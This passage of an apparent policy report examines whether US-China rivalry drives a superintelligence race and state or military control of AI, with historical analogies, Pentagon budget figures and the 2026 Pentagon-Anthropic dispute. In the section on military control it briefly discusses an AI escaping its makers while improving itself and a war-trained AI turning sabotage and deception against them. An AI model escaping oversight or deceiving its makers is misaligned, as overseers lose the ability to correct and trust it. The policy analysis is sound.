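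Later Chinese policy has put more weight on applying AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be oriented towards applications and that China should become self-reliant in it. That August the State Council set targets for its "AI Plus" programme, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a few years might also set such targets for factories, hospitals and phones, but it would be unlikely to give them so much prominence.

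CNAS considered four interpretations of China's aims and found some truth in each. It concluded that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Rendall and colleagues similarly see no sign that China is talking or acting, "at any rate in public", as though it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

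Some Chinese companies say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The company had already announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek's founder has also said that his aim is AGI. For now, these plans are evidence of a commercial race, but they could quickly become state plans because the Chinese government has far more power over its companies than the American government has over American ones.

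The Chinese armed forces offer stronger evidence of military competition. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the party congress that the country should develop unmanned, intelligent combat forces faster. In practice this means drones, targeting and faster decisions. The United States wants the same things, and neither country would need superintelligence to get them.

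China has certainly sped up its effort to make its own chips in response to the United States, which restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022. In May 2024 China set up a state investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for its semiconductor industry. Anyone building superintelligence would need advanced chips, so the fund brings China closer to it whatever the government intends. But China would want its own supply of chips for cars, phones and missiles even if superintelligence were impossible.

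China's treatment of foreign chips is evidence that it is not racing to superintelligence. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese developers were short of computing power, so this slowed them down. The government apparently cared more about reducing dependence on American suppliers than about speed, which makes much more sense in a competition that lasts decades than in one that might end in two years.

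The evidence on secrecy is mixed. Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models, which a state in a desperate race would surely forbid. But the press reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, though the officials may only fear that rivals will recruit or question the researchers. Rendall and colleagues' judgement therefore seems sound, but it is about public behaviour, and China can keep its military research secret.

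### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, discusses the rhetoric of the race in his essay *The most dangerous fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three colleagues have also studied how technology companies spread this story. Rendall and colleagues think that some people telling the story believe it, while others may exaggerate on purpose. They compare the companies to earlier groups that had inside information, stood to gain from confrontation and overstated a foreign threat.

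The companies have something to gain from the idea of a race with China. Leading the Future, a political action committee that Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support, argues that rules on AI would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Niall Ferguson. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife also gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a committee aligned with Trump. Zuckerberg has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would benefit Meta whatever China was doing.

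An interested party can still be right, and interests within the industry differ. Nvidia has campaigned to sell more chips to China, while Amodei, who has warned about Chinese AI for years, has called for a slowdown. Niall Ferguson himself believes that the two superpowers are in a "barely controlled" race, and he wants a détente based on AI arms control, so he has no obvious reason to invent the danger. His description fits the wider contest over AI well, but it is weaker evidence that either government is trying to build superintelligence.

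In a trust dilemma, talk of a race could start one. If American speeches convinced Beijing that Washington was unlikely to hold back, racing would become the better choice for China even if nothing had changed in American laboratories. The new vocabulary could make this worse. A Chinese analyst who reads that the Pentagon has opened a Super Intelligence Office, and that the head of American intelligence leads a Super Intelligence Task Force, has to know the statutory definition to see how little has happened.

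China's plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017, well before most American talk of racing to AGI, so that talk did not create the rivalry. Chinese officials also probably learned more about American intentions from the 2022 chip controls than from any speech. But talk of a race could turn a broad competition into a narrower and more dangerous one by persuading both governments that superintelligence is the only goal that matters.

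Comparisons with the Manhattan Project encourage that belief. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, though she finds them useful in one respect, because they draw attention to the danger of letting one person make enormous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to make a biological weapon. But releasing a powerful tool to the general public has no nuclear equivalent. The Manhattan Project also had one customer, one product and a desert test that proved the product worked. Superintelligence has no such clear endpoint, and a government that accepts the comparison may also assume that an enemy is close to reaching one.

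### Two imagined leads

The United States wrongly assumed that it was racing Germany to build the atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin the previous December and the German army had begun a uranium project. But by 1942 the army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The United States set up the Manhattan Project that August, eventually spending about $2 billion on it and employing more than 120,000 people at its peak. The German project cost around 8 million Reichsmarks, or $2 million, roughly a thousandth as much.

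In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost everyone else stayed, although the project had lost its original purpose. By then it had a large staff and a bomb that nearly worked, and the United States was still at war with Japan. The project tested the first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

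The "missile gap" began with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his campaign for president. By September 1961 spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The true number was probably four, while the United States had several dozen.

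The missile gap was imaginary, so American leaders could have ordered fewer missiles. Instead, the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles by 1967, and the Soviet Union passed that total around 1970. Belief in the gap was only one cause of this build-up. The armed forces and their suppliers wanted more missiles anyway, and the Soviet government had a strong reason to catch up after backing down over Cuba in 1962.

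AI would make such mistakes harder to correct, because satellite photographs could not reveal a rival's progress as they did in 1961. American officials in the 1950s feared that their country was behind, whereas Trump says it is well ahead and treats safety rules as a threat to that lead. A government can therefore neglect safety to stay ahead of a rival that may not be trying to build superintelligence.

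Sceptics can be wrong too. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. China could likewise begin a superintelligence project before American analysts believed it had. Its companies might then stop releasing their best models, and its leading researchers might stop publishing. They now share so much that a silence like the one Flyorov noticed would be fairly easy to spot.

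## Why rivalry might put development in military hands

Companies build the most capable AI today, but many people who expect states to race doubt that governments will let companies control superhuman AI. Tomasik thought that powerful states would allow this only if their armed forces were "very naive". Foreign spies might steal the technology from a company close to building superhuman AI, or the company's owners might use it to take power themselves. A government that feared a foreign rival would be reluctant to accept either risk.

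In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to react late and then all at once, as they had to Covid-19. Each generation of models would convince more scientists, until a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in an American laboratory persuaded the government to act. A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site. There is no public sign of such a project, but his deadline has not passed.

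*America's Superintelligence Project* makes the fullest case about spies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for it, and one researcher told them of a running joke at work that the company was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did. American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more than the US government about what those companies have achieved.

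This is a strong reason for a government to protect the work, but not necessarily to do it itself. Intelligence agencies could vet the staff and guard the data centres while the researchers kept working for the company. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists the Harrises asked doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day, because AI moves too fast.

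### Advantages of a state

A state might overtake the companies because it had more money, kept secrets better, could give orders, or was willing to work at a loss.

In a passage about regulation in his 2015 blog posts *Machine Intelligence, Parts 1 & 2*, Sam Altman remarked in passing that governments could outspend any company, but he gave no figures. Ten years later, the Harrises thought the US government would struggle to pay for a superintelligence project alone. They cited forecasts that the largest cloud-computing companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

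A frightened government could still find the money. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent more than a third of its output on the military. But the Harrises suspect that by the time Congress was frightened enough to fund a project with reasonable security, it would be too late to start one.

States can also keep secrets that companies can't, because they can vet people for years and imprison those who leak. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, devised essentially the same encryption method that three academics in the United States published four years later. GCHQ did not disclose this until 1997, so Tomasik's suggestion that the military might already be ahead in secret is not absurd. But a frontier model would be harder to hide than Cocks's work, because it would need a data centre and he needed only pencil and paper.

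A state's most important advantage is probably its legal power to compel. The Defense Production Act, an American law of 1950, lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and make companies accept contracts that national defence requires. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a president might use the act to take so much computing power for a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would effectively ban competitors without formally nationalising them, although it is doubtful that the law allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

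Governments can sometimes control knowledge too. Altman gave the example of SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company developed it, and the US government classified it even though the information was privately held.

Talent is much harder to compel. A government can order a company to hand over a model, but it cannot make researchers have good ideas, and they may resign or emigrate. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* notes that presidents have used the Defense Production Act to redirect physical goods, such as medical supplies during the pandemic. That precedent applies better to chips and power stations than to researchers.

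Finally, a state can pay for something that no customer wants. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and no investor would have funded it in the hope of a return. State funding matters less for AI, because investors already pay for more capable models, but it could matter for security, oversight and research on keeping AI under control, which the Harrises think the government would have to fund itself. A state could also keep a finished superintelligence off the market, whereas a company with investors to repay would want to sell access.

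### Forms of military control

Armed forces could control the development of AI without employing a single AI researcher.

| Form | Who employs the researchers | What the armed forces control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house laboratory | The armed forces or a security agency | The whole project | GCHQ's secret work on encryption |
| Seizure | The state, or a company under its orders | Existing staff, equipment and results | The US Navy's takeover of radio in 1917 |
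| Contract | A company | The specification and the finished product | Boeing's B-29 bomber |
| Direction | A company | Particular decisions, through licences, orders or influence over the board | The Navy's part in founding RCA |

The US Navy first seized American radio and later directed it from outside. When the United States entered the First World War, the Navy took over the country's commercial stations. Rival companies held patents on different parts of a good radio set, so no company could lawfully make one alone. The Navy promised to protect manufacturers from lawsuits, which let them combine the best parts. After the war, the Navy asked for a permanent monopoly on radio, but Congress refused. The Navy then encouraged General Electric to buy the American branch of Marconi, a British company, and to found the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which kept the technology out of foreign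 control. A naval officer attended RCA's board meetings.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to contract with AI companies rather than seize them. He expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He acknowledges that this would give private companies an unusually large role in developing a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess an assembled one.

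*Soft Nationalization* predicts a more gradual process, in which the US government adds measures one at a time as its fears grow. The paper lists thirteen kinds, from closer oversight to government shareholdings. With these, the government could control the uses of AI that affect national security while owning little or nothing. Full nationalisation would be a last resort, partly because the companies are worth trillions of dollars and have built their business plans around AI. One reader replied that a government alarmed enough about superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. The history of radio supports both views, since the obstacles to a takeover disappeared during war and returned afterwards.

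For many purposes, a contract with an AI company would be enough. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives the example of Devin, a coding agent. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of a set of programming problems, but it solved 14 to 23 per cent with the software that Devin's makers had put around it. Armed forces could likewise add their own data and tools to a commercial model and get a system nobody else had. That works for logistics or targeting, but less well if the underlying model is itself the decisive weapon, because the company would still have it.

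The Chinese government has less need to take over AI companies. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it can steer private firms through licences, government purchases, access to computing power and the Communist Party's own channels. A takeover might drive away a company's best researchers and cause it to fall behind its competitors, even if it had privileged use of state computers.

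State control need not be military, either. The Harrises concluded that if one American department oversaw a superintelligence project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy, a civilian body that also makes the country's nuclear weapons. Foreign rivalry is also not the only motive for state control. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall says the government should prepare for nationalisation in case AGI threatens the constitutional order at home.

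### Who might escape, and who would be shut out

The first way to escape confiscation on Tomasik's list is a breakthrough too sudden for anyone to react. The history of the atomic bomb makes this plausible. Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt in August 1939, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941, 28 months later. In between, as Aschenbrenner recounts, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and an official committee ignored a British report that a bomb could be built. If a government took that long to respond to an intelligence explosion that lasted a year, the explosion would be over before the government acted.

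A developer might also hide. Tomasik thought that better surveillance would make hiding harder. The need for enormous data centres also makes it harder, unless somebody finds a method that uses few chips.

The developers might instead move to a country willing to shelter them. Tomasik suspected that other states would prevent this, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad. The host country's armed forces would also have as much reason as any to want the AI, so moving might only change which government took it.

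A government might also foresee superhuman AI and decide not to take over its development, a possibility Tomasik's list leaves out. Officials could conclude that a takeover would slow the work and help their rival, so rivalry can discourage state control of private developers as well as encourage it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race lets companies shape policy to entrench their own position. The American government's reluctance to restrain its AI companies, partly because of China, fits this account.

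*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that small companies, universities and volunteers could not afford to compete if training a frontier model cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the largest technology companies, national governments or an American-led alliance would be left. Cost alone would exclude smaller groups, though a state that reserved chips for its own use or banned private work would exclude them more completely.

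A small state could try to join an alliance. Aschenbrenner proposes one modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. That precedent is discouraging for junior partners, because Congress cut off Britain's access to the work three years later.

### The record of military and civilian innovation

Tomasik argued that the US government makes technical breakthroughs "when it really tries", citing the Manhattan Project, the Space Race and ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network that grew into the internet. The Manhattan Project and the Space Race support his claim well, and neither had many paying customers.

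ARPANET is a more complicated case. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a network that would break messages into small blocks and route them around damage. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, declined to build it. The Pentagon's research agency later paid for ARPANET, which used the same basic method and carried its first message in 1969. But a private firm built its switching computers under contract, and universities were its main early users. The military moved its own traffic to a separate network in 1983. By 1995 commercial companies were running the internet's main lines in the United States, and civilian demand has driven most of the internet's growth since.

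Civilian buyers overtook the military even faster in microchips. In 1962 the US government bought practically every integrated circuit that American companies made, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 its share had fallen to 37 per cent by value. Intel developed its first microprocessor, launched in 1971, for a Japanese calculator maker. The US Navy had a comparable set of chips for its F-14 fighter a year earlier, but it kept the design secret until 1998, so hardly anyone learned from it. By 1980 military chips were so far behind commercial ones that the Pentagon began a programme to catch up, at a cost of about $1 billion. In 1994 the defence secretary, William Perry, told the armed forces to use commercial products and standards wherever they could.

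Military funding tends to matter most before a technology has customers, and civilian funding overtakes it once there is a mass market. AI already has a mass market, so if this pattern holds, companies should stay ahead and armed forces should buy from them. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses of superintelligence to follow military ones, as Boeing's 707 airliner followed its bombers, but so far military uses of AI have followed civilian ones.

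This evidence may not apply to superhuman AI. The Pentagon could let civilian chipmakers pull ahead because it could buy what they made, and because nobody expected a better microprocessor to let one state overpower all the others. If leaders came to expect that of AI, the history of the atomic bomb would be a better guide to their behaviour than the history of the microprocessor.

### What military control would do to the AI

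In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a superintelligence from a defence project would develop faster than others but have "a distorted value system".

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI could improve itself faster with its makers' help than while working against them. An AI working against its makers has to escape from them and improve itself at the same time, and each task gets in the way of the other. An AI that shares its makers' aims can improve itself with their help, and they can restart it if it gets stuck. Turchin and Denkenberger think the owners most willing to help an AI gain power in the outside world would probably be military.

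The advantage of cooperation is plausible, but a company seeking profit would also help its AI improve. A military project would be faster only if it had more computers or better people, or took fewer precautions. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) questions whether the public sector could build a "shadow version" of what the AI industry has achieved. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) notes that a single project could pool everyone's chips, but would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive.

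The argument about values is more worrying. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI to prefer the tools it has already tested, so one built for war would tend to choose force over negotiation. It might keep arming against imagined enemies and never return to its original purpose, much as the Soviet Union spent heavily on its armed forces at the expense of its workers. It would also have to divide people into enemies and everyone else. If two rival states each had an AI that aimed to kill everyone on the other side, the two together would be as dangerous as a single AI that wanted to kill everyone.

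These are arguments from analogy, and no experiments support them. Armed forces also have strong reasons to want weapons that do only what their commanders order. The Harrises want a superintelligence project to produce ways of stopping adversaries, and they say that such a capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably. But they also want the project to join offensive operations against Chinese AI from the first day. An AI trained for that work would get a lot of practice at sabotage and deception, the skills its makers would least want it to use against them.

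Much would depend on the form of military control. If the armed forces adapted a commercial model, they would start with one that its makers had trained to be safe for civilians, whereas an in-house laboratory could leave that training out. A government might also try to remove a company's limits on its model. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed who should set such limits.

Bostrom warned that secrecy would stop competing teams from sharing what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replied that it would also stop them from sharing what they learned about making AI more capable, which would slow progress. He found the overall effect unclear.

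### A few state projects or a dozen companies

Simple arithmetic seems to support Tomasik's view that a few governments could compromise more easily than a dozen private developers. Suppose each party to an agreement has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it, independently of the others. The chance that every party keeps it is then 81 per cent for two states and about 28 per cent for twelve companies.

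This comparison is too favorable to the states. Twelve companies in one country do not have to trust each other, because a law can bind them all, but no such law can bind two rival states. A government strong enough to take over every AI company could presumably regulate them instead, and still negotiate with its rival on their behalf.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) nevertheless describes one advantage of a national project. If the government later decided that the work was too dangerous, it would have fewer developers to stop, and it could assign the same researchers to design ways to enforce a halt. But other states might see the project as an attempt to build extremely threatening weapons.

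Forethought doubts that merging the American projects would calm the race with China. China might speed up in response and try harder to steal the results. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. A merger wouldn't end all competition at home either, since teams inside one project can still race each other. In the 1950s, for example, the US Army and the US Air Force built separate missiles, Jupiter and Thor, with much the same range. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, leaving no competitor with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing.

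Some of these dangers depend on how the government designs the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model, and a protected way for staff to object. The project would also need a fast channel for warnings, perhaps like CRITIC, a system that American intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning would help only if the people who received it were willing to stop, and they might be reluctant because they would have started the project out of fear of coming second.

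## Who holds the money, computers and researchers in 2026

Nobody has shown publicly that any armed force was building a frontier model in 2026. But the Pentagon asked Congress that year for enough money to own some of the largest AI computers in the world. A military laboratory would need such computers, as well as researchers who could use them.

### The Pentagon's request

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) includes $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that link commanders, sensors and weapons, according to *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Of this, $46 billion would go to a "sovereign AI arsenal", $6.8 billion to fitting commercial and in-house AI into existing systems, $2.3 billion to Maven and a network for directing fire, and $2.2 billion to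 research on AI methods. These items do not account for the remaining $1.2 billion. The Pentagon requested about 21 times as much for the arsenal as for research on AI methods.

Press reports have put the cost of the arsenal at $4.2 billion, $29.5 billion and $46 billion. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that the $46 billion total consists of $29.5 billion for equipment under the defence secretary's office, $4.2 billion for equipment at the Defense Information Systems Agency, and $12.3 billion for that agency's operations. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* treats the $4.2 billion as the whole programme. The $46 billion already includes the $29.5 billion for supercomputers, so adding the two figures counts the same money twice.

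The figures for drones overlap too. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would receive $54.6 billion, including $53.6 billion in one-time money and $1.0 billion from the regular budget.

| Figure | What it covers | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|
| $58.5 billion | AI and command networks | Includes the whole arsenal |
| $46.0 billion | The AI arsenal | Includes the $29.5 billion for supercomputing |
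| $29.5 billion | Secure data centres and AI supercomputers | Part of the arsenal |
| $29.5 billion | Command, communications and intelligence systems | A different set of programmes that happens to cost the same |
| $54.6 billion | The autonomous warfare group | Separate from the $58.5 billion |
| $54.0 billion | Drones and other remotely operated systems | Includes $39.2 billion of the group's money |
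| $74.2 billion | Drones and defences against them | Includes $53.6 billion of the group's money |

The $39.2 billion appears to be the group's one-time money minus the $14.4 billion it would spend on defences against drones. The last row comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), which adds $20.6 billion for other autonomous systems. In *A $1.5 trillion defense budget*, Isler uses a different total of $63 billion for autonomous systems and warns that the AI figure is probably too low because many programmes include AI without mentioning it.

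Very little of the drone money would help anyone build superintelligence. The group would spend $16.9 billion on buying unmanned systems, $13.5 billion on supplying them in the field and $4.3 billion on people and exercises. It would spend $4.5 billion on the software and controls that let drones work together.

### What the arsenal would be

The Pentagon wants to replace scattered clusters of chips with a single network that it owns, though contractors would own and run some of the capacity. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes plans for hardened data centres at several sites, equipped with the latest chips and secure enough for highly classified work. The Pentagon also wants regional centres near its overseas commands and computers in containers that troops could take with them.

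Under the Department of War's plans, the regional centres will support a "strategic training core", a phrase that bears directly on the military-laboratory claim. Officials may mean only adapting commercial models to secret data, which also counts as training. But the same machines could train a model from scratch if the Pentagon had people who knew how.

The arsenal would be large enough for that. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI computing for US government customers, adding almost 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. At that price, the arsenal's $33.7 billion for equipment would buy nearly 0.9 gigawatts, enough to run almost 600,000 advanced chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. By comparison, Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips in its Memphis data centre in 2025. The estimate is rough and overstates what the Pentagon would get, because hardened buildings cost more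 than ordinary ones and a dispersed network is harder to use for a single enormous training run. Even so, the arsenal would have computing on the scale of a frontier AI company.

Amazon alone planned to spend slightly more on computers for the government than the government asked to spend on its own.

### What Congress approved

The Pentagon asked for $1.1 trillion through the regular budget and $350 billion through *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority. The $350 billion included the entire arsenal and almost all the money for the autonomous warfare group. By August 2026, three of the four congressional defence committees had published bills that kept to the regular request and did not deal with the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The committees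 had backed $1.0 billion for the autonomous warfare group and nothing for the arsenal's $29.5 billion core.

Congress had enacted none of the 2027 defence budget by late August. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026) reports that the House had passed a budget outline allowing $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, and that the Senate's version allowed the same amount. If Congress divided the $60 billion in the proportions the Pentagon wanted, the arsenal would get about $7.9 billion. Both chambers had also passed stopgap bills to keep the government running into December. Such bills continue the previous year's regular funding, so they could not pay for the arsenal, which had never received regular funding.

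Senate appropriators drafted a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for missile defence, $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Those items total about $59 billion. Even if the remaining $10 billion or so all went to the arsenal, it would get less than a quarter of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

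The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the method of funding, not to AI. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it complains that companies will not expand production in response to one-time payments. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. CSIS is concerned that giving the defence secretary control of so much money, with so little public explanation, would limit what Congress could oversee. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House defence spending bill requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases.

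A government that believed its survival depended on superintelligence would probably not rely on a bill that might never pass to fund the necessary computers. The Pentagon also requested slightly more for critical minerals ($48.7 billion) and munitions ($47.0 billion) than for the arsenal.

### What the companies have

In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet, which owns Google, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Taking the middle of each range, the three companies would spend $505 billion in total. At that rate they would spend the price of the arsenal in under five weeks. Not all of the money is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI data centres are the main reason for the increase.

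The Pentagon requested $756.8 billion for new equipment and research of every kind, one and a half times the three companies' capital spending. The US government could therefore outspend them on AI if it gave up enough ships, missiles and aircraft. So far it has preferred to buy those, and the companies are ahead because they have made AI their first priority.

The gap in research is harder to close. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, three times what the Pentagon requested for research on AI methods in all of fiscal 2027. That comparison leaves out secret programmes. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified. Even if all of that went to one secret laboratory, its budget would be smaller than OpenAI's in 2025.

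Companies own most of the computers too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that their share of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers had risen from 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent. The US government's biggest planned AI supercomputer, Solstice, is civilian. The Department of Energy announced in October 2025 that Nvidia and Oracle would help it build the machine, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

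Researchers may be what the state lacks most. In 2025 most federal civil servants could earn no more than $195,200. That same year, Sam Altman said Meta was offering his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million. The Pentagon can pay some specialists more than the civil service limit, but nothing close to $100 million. In June 2025 the US Army tried another approach by commissioning four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. They were to advise the Army on technology while keeping their civilian careers.

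| | American armed forces | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $58.5 billion requested for AI and command networks, most of it dependent on a separate bill | About $505 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta |
| AI research | $2.2 billion requested for a year | $6.7 billion at OpenAI in half a year |
| Computers | Scattered clusters, with a large network planned | Most of the world's leading AI supercomputers |
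| Researchers | Specialists who adapt and test models, and a few part-time executives | Nearly all the Americans who train frontier models |
| Frontier models | Buys and adapts them | Build them |

In 2026 the US military mainly buys AI. It wants to become a major owner of computers, but its budget contains almost no sign that it wants to build frontier models itself. Owning the computers would still let the government set up a military laboratory faster. It could take over a company's project and move the models and staff into its own data centres, instead of waiting years for one to be built.

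### The dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can still be powerful, and the Pentagon tried to use that power in early 2026. In July 2025 it had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use on classified networks. Anthropic prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

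Defence officials argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces may do. A general would have reason to worry about relying on a weapon that a company could switch off in the middle of a war. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could reveal about people from data the government can buy.

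Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. According to press reports, Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to make the company comply or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. That label is meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

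When the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though critics doubted that its wording was as strict.

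The order to contractors was by far the most dangerous part for Anthropic. The lost agreement was worth at most $200 million, while the company's sales were about $14 billion a year. But Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power, are also military contractors, as is Nvidia. If they had followed Hegseth's announcement exactly as worded, Anthropic could hardly have trained another model.

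The Pentagon's formal notice in early March was much narrower than the order, and Amodei said it applied only to the use of Claude in work on military contracts. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended Trump's order and the supply-chain label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, issued under a different law, while it considered the case. In September Amodei signed Trump's voluntary accord at the White House.

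The dispute is good evidence that the US government can badly hurt a frontier company, but weaker evidence that it can take one over. When the Pentagon could not get an unrestricted Claude from Anthropic, it got another company's model, which was enough for its purposes because several firms sell models of similar quality. If one company were far ahead of the rest, officials would have no comparable alternative and much more reason to use force.

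### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act, most of which Congress has to renew every few years, gives the president three main kinds of power:

- **Priority.** The government can make a company accept its order and fill it before anyone else's, if the order serves national defence.
- **Allocation.** It can direct materials, services and facilities to defence. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.
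- **Investment and information.** It can lend to manufacturers, promise to buy their products, and demand information about an industry. President Biden used the power to demand information when he required AI developers to report their safety tests in 2023.

The government's case would be strongest if it ordered a company to sell it an existing model ahead of other customers. Its power to remove the company's conditions is more doubtful. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the customer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained without its safeguards was a product it did not sell. The government could have replied that "terms of sale" in the rules does not cover limits on use. No court has decided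 the question.

The Act does not let a president nationalise a company. The original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which he had ordered to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Wilfully disobeying the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is tiny for a firm of this size, or up to a year in prison, which might deter executives. A court could also order the company to comply.

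A superintelligence project might benefit most from the priority power. A president could use this power to put the project at the front of the queue for Nvidia's chips, without taking so many that nobody else could train a frontier model.

### The argument over nationalisation

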